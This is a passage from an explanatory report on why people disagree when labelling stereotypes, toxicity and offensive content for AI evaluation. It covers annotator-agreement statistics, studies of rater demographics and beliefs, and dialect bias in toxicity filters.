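The remaining reasons included objectification, sexism and the stereotype being false. Among people who saw no harm, 96 percent of the reasons were that the association was not negative. Someone who looks for an insult will find nothing wrong with linking women and dinner tables, since cooking is not shameful, but someone who asks whom the link excludes will object.

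People may also have different victims in mind. The complaint about men who cook concerns harm to men from a stereotype about women. When participants named either women or men as the harmed group, women named women 79 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 67 to 88 percent), and men named women 67 percent of the time (51 to 80 percent). The intervals overlap so much that the gap may be due to chance.

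If people hold a stereotype because they keep seeing women with handbags, changing a model's output will do little while everything else they see stays the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remedy then lies partly with policymakers. They also point out that, as far as they can tell, eight methods for removing gender from the numerical representations of words would apply as much correction to "table" and "apple" as to "homemaker" and "doll".

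### Beliefs, behaviour and feelings

Saying that an association is harmful in general is different from being harmed by it. Wang and colleagues distinguish pragmatic harm, a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group, from experiential harm, the bad feelings that people themselves report, such as distress or shame. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, likewise want the definition of representational harm to cover more than effects on behaviour.

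The experiments compared three kinds of mistake by an image-recognition model. The model makes a stereotype-reinforcing error if it wrongly detects an oven in a picture of a woman, and a stereotype-violating error if it wrongly detects one in a picture of a man. It makes a neutral error if it wrongly detects an object with no gender association, such as a bowl.

To look for pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues asked 600 people to imagine searching the photo album on their phone. Some saw a page of eight results for "oven", five correct and three wrong, each labeled as such in a caption. The three wrong pictures showed women in one version and men in another. All five correct pictures contained both an oven and a bowl, so the neutral version could use the same eight pictures as the version with women and change only the search word, to "bowl". Other participants saw hair dryers and toothbrushes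 instead. The researchers chose ovens and hair dryers because, of the associations with women, earlier participants had rated ovens the most harmful and hair dryers the least.

Participants first described the page in a few sentences, then wrote tags and captions for new pictures. Many online participants tag and caption pictures for pay, so if the page influenced what they wrote, the stereotype could enter the next training dataset. After seeing the page of results again, participants estimated who uses ovens and who tends to be the homemaker, rated women's warmth and competence, and reported feelings towards women such as respect, pity and envy. They also answered questions from a scale of sexist attitudes. After correction for the number of comparisons, there was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any measure.

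Three wrong pictures are very little exposure, however, and add little to what anyone who grew up hearing that women belong in the kitchen has already learned. Two earlier experiments cited by Wang and colleagues found small shifts in belief. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) showed people skewed image results for occupations, which accounted for about 7 percent of their opinion of how many women and men work in those occupations. Metaxa and colleagues (2021) found shifts of roughly 5 percent, with great variance. Wang and colleagues think that repeated stereotypes have effects too diffuse and slow for a survey experiment to detect, and that long-term observation would be a better way to study them. Their result makes a large immediate effect unlikely but is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

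Effects on people's feelings were easier to detect. In the next experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). A larger experiment, with 60 objects from Open Images, asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed each error made them. The table gives the difference in average ratings, adjusted for individual differences in the larger experiment. A positive number means people found the stereotype-reinforcing error worse, and an asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

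| Stereotype-reinforcing errors compared with | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors (100 people) | .62 | 1.06 | .18* |
| Stereotype-violating errors (100 people) | .28* | .73 | −.16* |
| Neutral errors (300 people) | .50 | .67 | .33 |
| Stereotype-violating errors (300 people) | −.04* | .25 | −.34 |

In the first experiment, women rated an imaginary oven in a picture of a woman about one point worse than an imaginary bowl on a ten-point scale, while men rated the two about the same. In the larger experiment, both women and men rated stereotype-reinforcing errors as worse than neutral ones, but the effect was twice as large for women.

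In the last row, women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype a quarter of a point worse on average than errors that violated one, while men rated the violating errors a third of a point worse. These differences largely cancelled out across the 300 participants, so an auditor who pooled the ratings would have concluded that the direction of the error made no difference.

### Lipstick on men

To find out why men objected to stereotype-violating errors, Wang and colleagues went back to the 40 gendered objects in the larger experiment and marked by hand the 13 that a person could wear. Nine of these were associated with women, such as lipstick, necklaces and perfume, and four with men, such as ties and cowboy hats.

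For objects that no one wears, such as trucks and wine glasses, women rated the reinforcing errors .49 worse than the violating ones, while men rated the two about the same (−.03). For wearable objects, ratings shifted towards finding the violating error worse, by .69 among women and .94 among men. As a result, men rated it .97 worse for a model to wrongly report something like lipstick on a man than on a woman. Women rated it .20 worse, which may be chance. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating with a new set of objects.

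Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is "precarious manhood", the psychological idea that men feel they must keep proving their masculinity and become anxious when something threatens it. The other is transphobia, here a negative reaction to a mismatch between someone's perceived gender and what they wear. If either is right, they argue, designers should give these reports less weight. They conclude that harm cannot be the only guide to which errors to fix. In the earlier conference version, *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* (2023), Wang, Bai and colleagues made the narrower point that the presence of harm alone should not set priorities.

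For example, suppose a company takes the men's ratings at face value and makes its photo search much less likely to report lipstick on men. The search will make fewer upsetting mistakes, but it will also work less well for men who do wear lipstick, because it will miss pictures of them.

The experiment recorded only how upset people were, and the explanations added afterwards are less well supported. Some men may have feared that others would laugh at a man whose photo album lists him under "lipstick", which need not involve any hostility towards trans people. If women also dislike clothing errors on men a little more, as their ratings suggest, anxiety about one's own manhood can't be the whole explanation.

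Part of the argument holds regardless of why people gave the ratings they did. Women and men in the larger experiment ranked the same errors in opposite orders, and Wang and colleagues note that a change that reduces reinforcing errors will also affect the number of violating ones. Even a designer who accepts every report as sincere and legitimate has to decide how much each should count, which the ratings do not determine.

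Discounting the men's reports goes a step further and is risky, because someone who thinks complaints about ovens are oversensitive could likewise call them an expression of ideology and discount them. Wang and colleagues use two ideas from philosophy to explain why the cases differ. Epistemic injustice is the wrong of giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Standpoint epistemology holds that people in a subordinate position can often see things about it that others miss. Both ideas give reasons to listen carefully to women about kitchens. But applying them requires deciding who is subordinate in each case, which is harder for an effeminate man whom other people mock. Whether affected groups should have the final say is a separate dispute.

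Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's 50 percent threshold favours the majority's view of what counts as a stereotype. If a tenth of the population knows an association as an old insult and the rest have never heard of it, the object will count as neutral. The survey also asked raters to report society's stereotypes, so the 12 to 11 split over ovens is a factual disagreement about what other Americans believe. It is little evidence of what the 23 raters believe themselves.

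### Other raters, other pictures

Groups of raters also differ in how they judge generated images, though the differences can be small. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports the chance that a rater from one group gives a picture a higher harm score than a rater from another, with .50 meaning no difference. The chance was .55 for women compared with men, .57 for Black compared with white raters, and .503 for Generation Z compared with Generation X. When raters were asked about harm to other people instead of themselves, the first two figures fell to .52 and .53. Knowing a rater's gender would therefore barely help predict a particular answer.

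Agreement also depends on the kind of stereotype. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), twelve people scored 300 generated pictures from 0 to 5 for how strongly each reflected a stereotype. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was .65 for gender and .37 for disability. The researchers excluded a thirteenth rater, whose scores correlated with the others' at about .3 in both rounds, below a minimum of .4 set in advance. Such a check catches careless raters, but it would also remove a careful rater who saw the pictures differently.

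### Stereotypes across countries

Wang and colleagues studied English speakers in the United States. Projects covering more of the world have encountered more disagreement, and several removed much of it before they began measuring.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 language models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and the researchers recorded which other traits the models added. They found 1,580 associations that occurred more often than chance would explain. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then judged the associations, with about eight people rating each one. They rated whether the association reinforced a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether it was common in reality. An association counted as harmful if its median harm rating was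 at least 4 on a five-point scale.

Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose a single country because they expected raters from cultures with opposing views of a stereotype to produce polarised scores that would dilute the signal. That is sensible for comparing 23 models against one fixed standard, but the study can't show how far people around the world agree. The panel was also 90 percent white, and Le Jeune and colleagues accept that it may have missed harms that British people don't recognise. Roughly half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. For example, a link between rural people and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries.

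The same models also rated the associations, and their scores correlated fairly well with the panel's (.62). But the models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than the panel did (by .12 of a point) and stereotypes about age, religion, income or immigration as less harmful (by .13 to .31). Le Jeune and colleagues call these lower ratings a blind spot, since work on fairness has long focused on gender. They add that models and people might disagree about different attributes if the panel were different.

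Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, studied pictures of people from 135 nationalities. They took the 1,994 attributes in an existing list of stereotypes and asked three raters whether each could be shown in a picture. The raters all lived in the United States and identified with Asian, European or North American origins. Jha and colleagues kept only the 385 attributes on which no rater expressed doubt or disagreement, which included "sombrero" but not "intelligent".

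Other US residents then looked at pictures from Stable Diffusion and marked the attributes they saw. On average, an attribute stereotypically associated with a nationality was three times as likely to appear in pictures of that nationality as a randomly chosen attribute. This is good evidence that the generator reproduces visible stereotypes already on the list. But the test leaves out four fifths of the attributes, including those for which people might disagree most about what a picture conveys, and it relies on how US residents interpret pictures of people from other countries.

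For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 annotations of real and generated pictures of six ordinary things, such as cars, cooking pots and shop fronts. One person in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia completed each task. Generated pictures of Africa often showed rudimentary infrastructure, and those of Europe cobbled alleys, which were rare in the real photographs. Annotators in different places often disagreed about whether such exaggerated pictures represented a region. A rater who takes the cobbles as proof that a street is European will approve a picture that another rejects as a cliché. Hall and colleagues recommend asking people both inside and outside the region, and advise against reducing their answers to a majority vote.

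*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort to have Latin American communities supply the stereotypes themselves. At a workshop and in an online event, 83 people from 15 countries collected 4,789 associations between a nationality and an attribute. Participants rated how well known other people's entries were in their own region and could add new ones. Many entries are harmless, such as the link between Chileans and piscola, a drink.

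People disagreed most about negative traits. Ivetta and colleagues took the associations with at least two ratings and compared the fifth with the most varied ratings to the rest. Negative traits were nearly three times as common in that fifth, while people agreed most about sport. But only about a quarter of all the associations had two or more ratings, so many of these disagreements were between just two people.

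Raters were also more likely to recognise positive and neutral associations about their own nationality than about others. Ivetta and colleagues see this as leniency towards one's own group. But raters were asked what is known in their region, so they may instead have been reporting what they hear: Chileans may hear more praise of Chileans than Peruvians do. Either way, a dataset of stereotypes about a country will differ depending on whether its own citizens or its neighbours checked the entries.

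Requiring unanimity is the strictest way to handle such differences. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, built an audit of language models from Reddit posts in four languages. Three native speakers each gave every post one label, either "no stereotype" or a positive or negative stereotype about gender, race or religion. Sun kept a post only if all three chose the same stereotype label. This left 17,258 of 26,020 posts, and Sun took the final 12,000 from these.

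The rule kept 87 percent of the German posts and 85 percent of the French ones, but only 54 percent of the English and 47 percent of the Spanish. It discarded both posts on which the raters split and posts that all three considered free of stereotypes, so these percentages don't show how much people disagreed in each language. The audit measures only how models respond to posts that all three raters read the same way, and a model could behave quite differently on contested ones.

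### Noticing a skew

All of these studies told raters which association or picture to judge. People who look at a dataset without being told what to judge may not see the pattern. Chen, Sundar and Jang (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested this in three online experiments with 769 participants and a prototype that was supposed to recognise emotions in faces. In some versions, all the happy faces in the training data were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. In others, every face was of one race.

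Most participants reported no bias when they saw such data. They began to report it when they saw the system perform worse for one group, for example by misreading Black people's emotions but reading white people's correctly. According to Penn State's own account of the research, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, people who saw biased performance ignored the training data and judged the system by its results.

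The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to see a bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. As with the finding about women and ovens, the group that the association portrayed badly reacted to it more strongly.

Penn State describes the result as a failure to notice the skew, but the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Someone could notice that all the sad faces were Black and still assume that the finished system would treat everyone equally. Either way, asking people whether a dataset seems fair is a poor way to find a skew. Counting is more reliable, and people can then judge the patterns it reveals.

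## Why do people disagree when they label text as toxic or offensive?

The dataset *GoEmotions* (2020) contains about 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". One comment reads, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, lists how five annotators tagged it. Their choices were excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. The consensus version of the dataset keeps only emotions that at least two annotators chose, so the comment's ground truth is "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

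According to *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), three or five of the dataset's 82 annotators tagged each comment. At least two agreed on a label for 94 percent of comments, but three or more did so for only 31 percent. Kucharski also compared each annotator with the consensus using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. A language model trained on the consensus scored only .46, yet it matched the consensus better than 87 percent of annotators did. Kucharski's explanation is that the model had learned the researchers' rule for combining answers rather than how people read emotions.

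Labels such as "toxic" and "hateful" have more serious consequences, because platforms use them to decide which posts to remove. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) describes hate speech as a subject on which people hold very different beliefs and there is no objective truth.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 comments.

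| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: toxic | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ana: not toxic | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, but they would agree on many of them even if neither had read a word. Ana marks 20 percent of the comments as toxic and Ben marks 30 percent. If their choices were unrelated, they would both say "toxic" for .20 × .30 = 6 percent of the comments and both say "not toxic" for .80 × .70 = 56 percent. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o:

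κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (.80 − .62) / (1 − .62) = .47

Ana and Ben therefore achieved just under half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead: α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and on a rating scale it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. For Ana and Ben, alpha is also .47.

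*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of .27 for GoEmotions, which it calls low, and .46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, which it calls moderate. These descriptions follow a convention from 1977, but kappa values are hard to compare across datasets because kappa also depends on how common a label is. With Ana and Ben still agreeing on 80 comments, kappa would be .60 if each marked half of the comments as toxic, but .22 if each marked only 15.

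Kappa also doesn't show why two people disagree. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between random variation, which is unavoidable when people label things, and systematic disagreement, which depends on the items or the annotators. Both can produce the same table of labels, and therefore the same kappa.

### Five explanations for the same score

Ben marked 15 comments as toxic that Ana did not. Any of the following could explain them, and kappa would be .47 each time.

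| Cause | What might have happened | Evidence that would identify it | Would training the annotators remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Ben was tired and pressed the wrong key | He corrects himself when he sees the comments again | Partly, though breaks and checks may help more |
| Ambiguous items | Each comment could be a joke or a threat | Many annotators split on the same comments and can describe both readings | Only if a rule tells them which reading to choose |
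| Vague instructions | Nobody said whether swearing counts as toxic | Agreement rises after someone clarifies the rule | Mostly |
| Missing context | Ben could not see that the writers were quoting insults they had received | Answers converge when annotators see the whole conversation | No, they need the conversation |
| Experience or values | Ben thinks swearing in public is wrong | His answers are stable, and he objects to swearing wherever it appears | It can teach him to apply another rule, but he may still disagree with it |

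People often contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time. Two people with identical opinions who were both this inconsistent would also disagree with each other on about a quarter of the items. Some of the inconsistency is carelessness, but some probably comes from items on which a person is torn.

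*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to find labelling mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences as in SNLI (the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither) and wrote a reason for each label. They then reviewed their own reasons and each other's. On 188 pairs (37.6 percent), annotators judged labels of their own to be wrong, and on 258 (51.6 percent) they rejected a colleague's label. A label that its own annotator rejects is probably a mistake, but a colleague's rejection may just be a further disagreement. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so mistakes would probably be rarer in an ordinary sample.

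The wording of the question can matter as much as the text. In *SeedBERT* (2022), five annotators read the transcript of a video clip. All of them thought happiness was present, along with disgust or anger. But when they had to name the main emotion, two chose happiness, two chose anger and one chose disgust. In general, the annotators agreed well when they listed every emotion present and poorly when they picked one. A project that asks only for the main emotion would record disagreement even though the annotators largely agree about what the passage contains. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the different answers cannot all be right.

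Annotators also respond to what they think a label is for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged outfits against a dress code. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited, perhaps because they did not want to get anyone into trouble. An annotator who expects a "toxic" label to get a post deleted may hesitate in the same way. The paper also cites a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than half wanted more context for the items they label, and more than two thirds thought knowing the purpose of the task would help.

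How often each cause occurs depends on the task. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorted disagreements about offensive language into carelessness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common, according to Xu and Jurgens. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that posts with low agreement were not necessarily badly annotated. Training annotators better would therefore probably reduce disagreement more for sentence pairs than for insults.

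### Beliefs about racism and free speech

If values cause disagreement, people's beliefs should predict how they label posts. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes* with 641 people in the United States, of whom 85 percent were white, 13 percent Black, 59 percent liberal and 29 percent conservative. Everyone rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five used African American English without swearing, and five contained swearing but insulted no group. Participants then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including empathy, respect for tradition and support for unrestricted offensive speech.

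The table shows correlations between participants' characteristics and their ratings. A positive number means that people with more of the characteristic gave higher ratings, and a dash means that Sap and colleagues reported no clear association.

| Characteristic of the participant | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | African American English, rated as racist | Swearing, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
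| Racist beliefs | −.57 | .09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | .53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −.44 | .08 (nearly significant) | .17 |
| Traditionalism | −.24 | – | .25 |

Conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals to the anti-Black posts and higher ratings to the swearing. A general difference in strictness can't explain this, so adjusting each person's scores for how strict they usually are would not remove the disagreement.

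The first column has the largest correlations by far. Squaring −.57 shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts. But to some extent, the study measured the same opinion twice. The questionnaire measures racist beliefs partly by whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts reads, "Where is white history month?" A person who thinks that Black Americans face no disadvantage will probably see nothing racist in that question. The correlation still shows that the ratings reflect opinions, but it is weaker evidence that a deeper trait produces them.

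Ratings depended much less on participants' race than on their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58 percent of the time. *Whose View of Safety?* found a similar figure, 57 percent, for generated pictures. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, although Sap and colleagues had expected a difference.

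In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. People with racist beliefs again gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the association was weaker. Conservatives again gave posts in African American English higher ratings for racism, although some of these posts also contained swearing. This result was only nearly significant in the first study but was clear in the second. Sap and colleagues had deliberately asked for personal opinions, and they accept that detailed definitions of toxicity might narrow the differences, but they cite earlier research in which annotators with a definition still disagreed widely.

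### One hundred raters for each conversation

With only three to five raters per item, as most datasets have, it is hard to tell a minority opinion from a slip. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. (A companion set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.)

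The researchers removed 19 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 called conversations safe just over 60 percent of the time and unsafe 33 percent of the time, and were unsure in the rest. They all rated the same conversations, so differences between groups of raters can't be due to one group having seen worse material.

Which racial group appears to agree most can still depend on the measure of agreement. Latino raters agreed with each other most on a chance-corrected measure, but white raters agreed most when the measure was the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Someone arguing that one community has a settled view of safety could choose whichever measure supports the claim.

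A specialist in trust and safety, the field that sets and enforces rules for online content, also labelled each conversation, and five colleagues checked the label. The specialists' label differed from the raters' majority label in 34 percent of conversations. The specialists chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30 percent of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. Careless mistakes alone are unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, which suggests that the specialists used a stricter rule.

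*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap between specialists and ordinary raters to a difference in expertise. Specialists know the company's policies, which may rest on information that outsiders never see, while ordinary raters know from their own lives what hurts people in their position. Teaching raters the policies could close part of the gap, but it would not show that the policies identify the right harms. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that even with this many ratings, more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from careless answers and badly designed questions.

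### Who loses the vote

Most datasets publish one aggregated label for each item, usually the majority's answer. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined how well this label represents the individual annotators. They used eight labelling tasks from three datasets, covering hate speech, emotion and positive or negative sentiment. For each annotator, they calculated Cohen's kappa between that person's answers and the majority's on the same items.

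If all annotators disagreed with the majority about equally often, their kappas for agreement with the majority would be similar. They were fairly similar for joy. But 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below .3 for disgust, and about a third of the 1,481 people who judged sentiment also had a kappa below .3. The low figures for disgust may partly reflect kappa's sensitivity to rare labels. But each person's own vote counted toward the majority, which makes agreement look better than if the researchers had left that vote out.

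Prabhakaran and colleagues also had data on the race, gender and politics of the sentiment annotators. Agreement with the majority vote averaged a kappa of .42 for white annotators and .37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant, but those between women and men and between political groups were not. The racial gap of .05 is small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation was .26 for white annotators and .27 for Black annotators. So majority voting left out Black annotators' views slightly more often on average, but it also left out the views of many white annotators.

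Such results don't show whether the people who were outvoted were wrong. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if the group's average counts as the truth, anyone far from it is statistically biased. This doesn't make them prejudiced. Someone who knows the community a post refers to may recognise an insult that the others miss, in which case the average could reflect the others' prejudice. Choosing whether to keep such answers separate or combine them in some other way means deciding whose judgement should count.

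### Disagreement inside communities

One proposed remedy is to ask members of the group that a post concerns. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether such people agree about reclaimed slurs, words that others have used to demean a group and that some of its members now use with pride or affection. They chose 100 posts for each of three words: an anti-gay slur (the f-word), a slur for Black people (the n-word) and an insult for women (the b-word). They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. For each word, six to nine members of the group it targets labelled the posts.

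The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | .27 | .33 | .19 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | .07 | .18 | .05 |
| If the writer belongs to the community, should a moderation system report the post as hate speech? | .17 | .20 | .17 |
| If the writer does not belong to it, should the system report the post? | .24 | .25 | −.06 |

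All of these values are far below .80, the threshold Chance and colleagues give for high agreement. The value of −.06 may understate how much people agreed. If nearly everyone wanted the system to report outsiders who use the n-word, a few dissenting answers could push alpha close to zero.

Missing context explains some of the disagreement. One post joked about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense, and they labelled it differently. But annotators still disagreed on the last two questions, which told them whether to assume that the writer belonged to the community. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history also shaped how people read these words.

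Chance and colleagues gave the annotators no training because they expected them to understand the task already. Some annotators found it hard to tell the kinds of reclaimed use apart, so clearer instructions might have raised agreement on that question. The samples are also small, and no outsiders labelled the same posts, so the study can't show whether community members agree with each other more than outsiders do. It does show that an auditor may get different answers about a reclaimed slur from different members of the same community.

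### Group averages and individual answers

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual does from what their group does on average. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men call a comment toxic. By majority vote, the women would label it toxic and the men would not. Yet assuming that a particular woman finds it toxic would be wrong 40 percent of the time. Guessing "toxic" for all 200 people would be right 105 times, while guessing "toxic" for the women and "not toxic" for the men would be right 115 times. A difference of 15 percentage points between the groups therefore improves the guesses by only 5 points.

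Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether information about annotators' demographic groups improves predictions of their toxicity ratings. They used ratings of 22,360 comments by 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, which learned from that person's other ratings. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people randomly between the groups. The model with real groups did not predict ratings significantly better than the one with shuffled groups or the basic model. For women, the average F1 (out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones.

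This test is demanding because the basic model already accounts for how each person rates. If Ben's earlier answers show that he objects to swearing, knowing his age adds little to the prediction. The researchers also note that the comments covered toxicity in general. Group differences tend to be larger when the text is about the group itself, as when gay people judge homophobic posts.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing people's age, gender, race and education helps a language model predict how they will rate a text, including when it has seen none of their earlier ratings. The study used Llama 3 and five datasets, in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, adding the demographic details improved the predictions, but adding an arbitrary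 identification number improved them much more. For people new to the model, neither was much better than using the text alone. The demographic details had mainly helped with people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data and so worked like an identification number.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) dispute the 2023 result in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that single characteristics are too coarse, and that most annotators had rated too few comments for a separate model component to learn much about them. Using ratings from the same toxicity dataset, they combined eight characteristics, including income, political ideology and the importance of religion. Their model reached an F1 of .645, compared with .543 for a model with a component for each annotator and no demographic information.

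This large improvement does not show that identity predicts the answers of people the model has not seen. Zhang and Çöltekin used different comments for training and testing, but many of the same annotators. Their counts imply that at least 1,765 of the 2,656 annotators in the toxicity test had also contributed training data. Eight characteristics together may come close to identifying someone, so the model could have learned about individuals, as Llama 3 did. Political ideology is also a belief, and Sap's results suggest that beliefs predict ratings better than race does. Fleisig and colleagues similarly report that people's social media use and their views on whether online toxicity is a problem greatly help to predict how they label hate speech.

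*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the evidence on demographics looks contradictory. It treats each rating as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift associated with the rater's background, and a remainder specific to that rater. Averaging the ratings of n people shrinks the remainder's variance from σ² to σ²/n but leaves the shift the same size. Demographic information should therefore look nearly useless for predicting one person's rating and more useful for predicting the average of many.

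This pattern appeared in DICES and two other datasets. Asking language models to reason about how each rater's background might affect the answer barely changed their accuracy in predicting individual raters' answers, from .587 to .588. Accuracy in predicting the majority view rose from .673 to .690, and the mean squared error in the predicted share of raters who found a text offensive fell from .191 to .128. In smaller models trained on the task, demographic information slightly reduced accuracy for individuals but still improved the predicted shares.

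In these three datasets, no single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people rated the same text. Pairs of raters agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time overall, and belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points. Even when the figures are this small, most people in one group can choose the opposite label from most people in another. In the example of 100 women and 100 men, gender accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation, and two women agree about 52 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a woman and a man. Yet an auditor who recruits only men would get the opposite label from an auditor who recruits only women, and recruiting just one woman and one man would show almost nothing about how women and men differ.

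## How far can the choice of labels change an audit's result?

Suppose a content filter checks 100 comments in each of two dialects and flags 20 in the first and 10 in the second as toxic. To find out whether the filter treats the dialects equally, an auditor can compare false positive rates, the share of harmless comments that it flags. The auditor needs to know which comments are harmless, so someone has to label all 200.

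If the majority of annotators call all the flagged comments and no others toxic, the filter has made no mistakes and both rates are zero. But speakers of the first dialect might call only 8 of its 20 flagged comments toxic. By their labels, 92 comments in that dialect are harmless and the filter flagged 12 of them, a false positive rate of 13 percent. The filter is the same, but the auditor has used a different label set, meaning one complete assignment of labels to the same items.

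In the last row of this table, speakers of the second dialect also label their own comments and call 4 of the 10 flagged ones toxic.

| Who labels the comments | False positives, first dialect | False positives, second dialect |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of all annotators | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| Speakers of the first dialect label their own, the majority labels the rest | 12 of 92 (13%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
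| Speakers of each dialect label their own | 12 of 92 (13%) | 6 of 96 (6%) |

New labels can also reveal toxic comments that the filter missed. If speakers of the first dialect recognise insults in 5 comments that the filter let through and the majority labelled as non-toxic, then by their labels the filter has missed 5 of 13 toxic comments.

The auditor could avoid labels by comparing how often the filter flags comments in each dialect, which is 20 percent for one and 10 percent for the other. These rates don't depend on how anyone reads the comments, but calling the difference a bias assumes that toxic comments are equally common in both dialects, which is the equal-shares reference standard.

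### African American English on Twitter

African American English is a variety of English spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. Its speakers understand "I saw his ass yesterday" to mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity filter from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 percent and the second a score under 10 percent. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce a study of where such scores come from.

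They examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train filters. Online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of .42) or "abusive" (.35).

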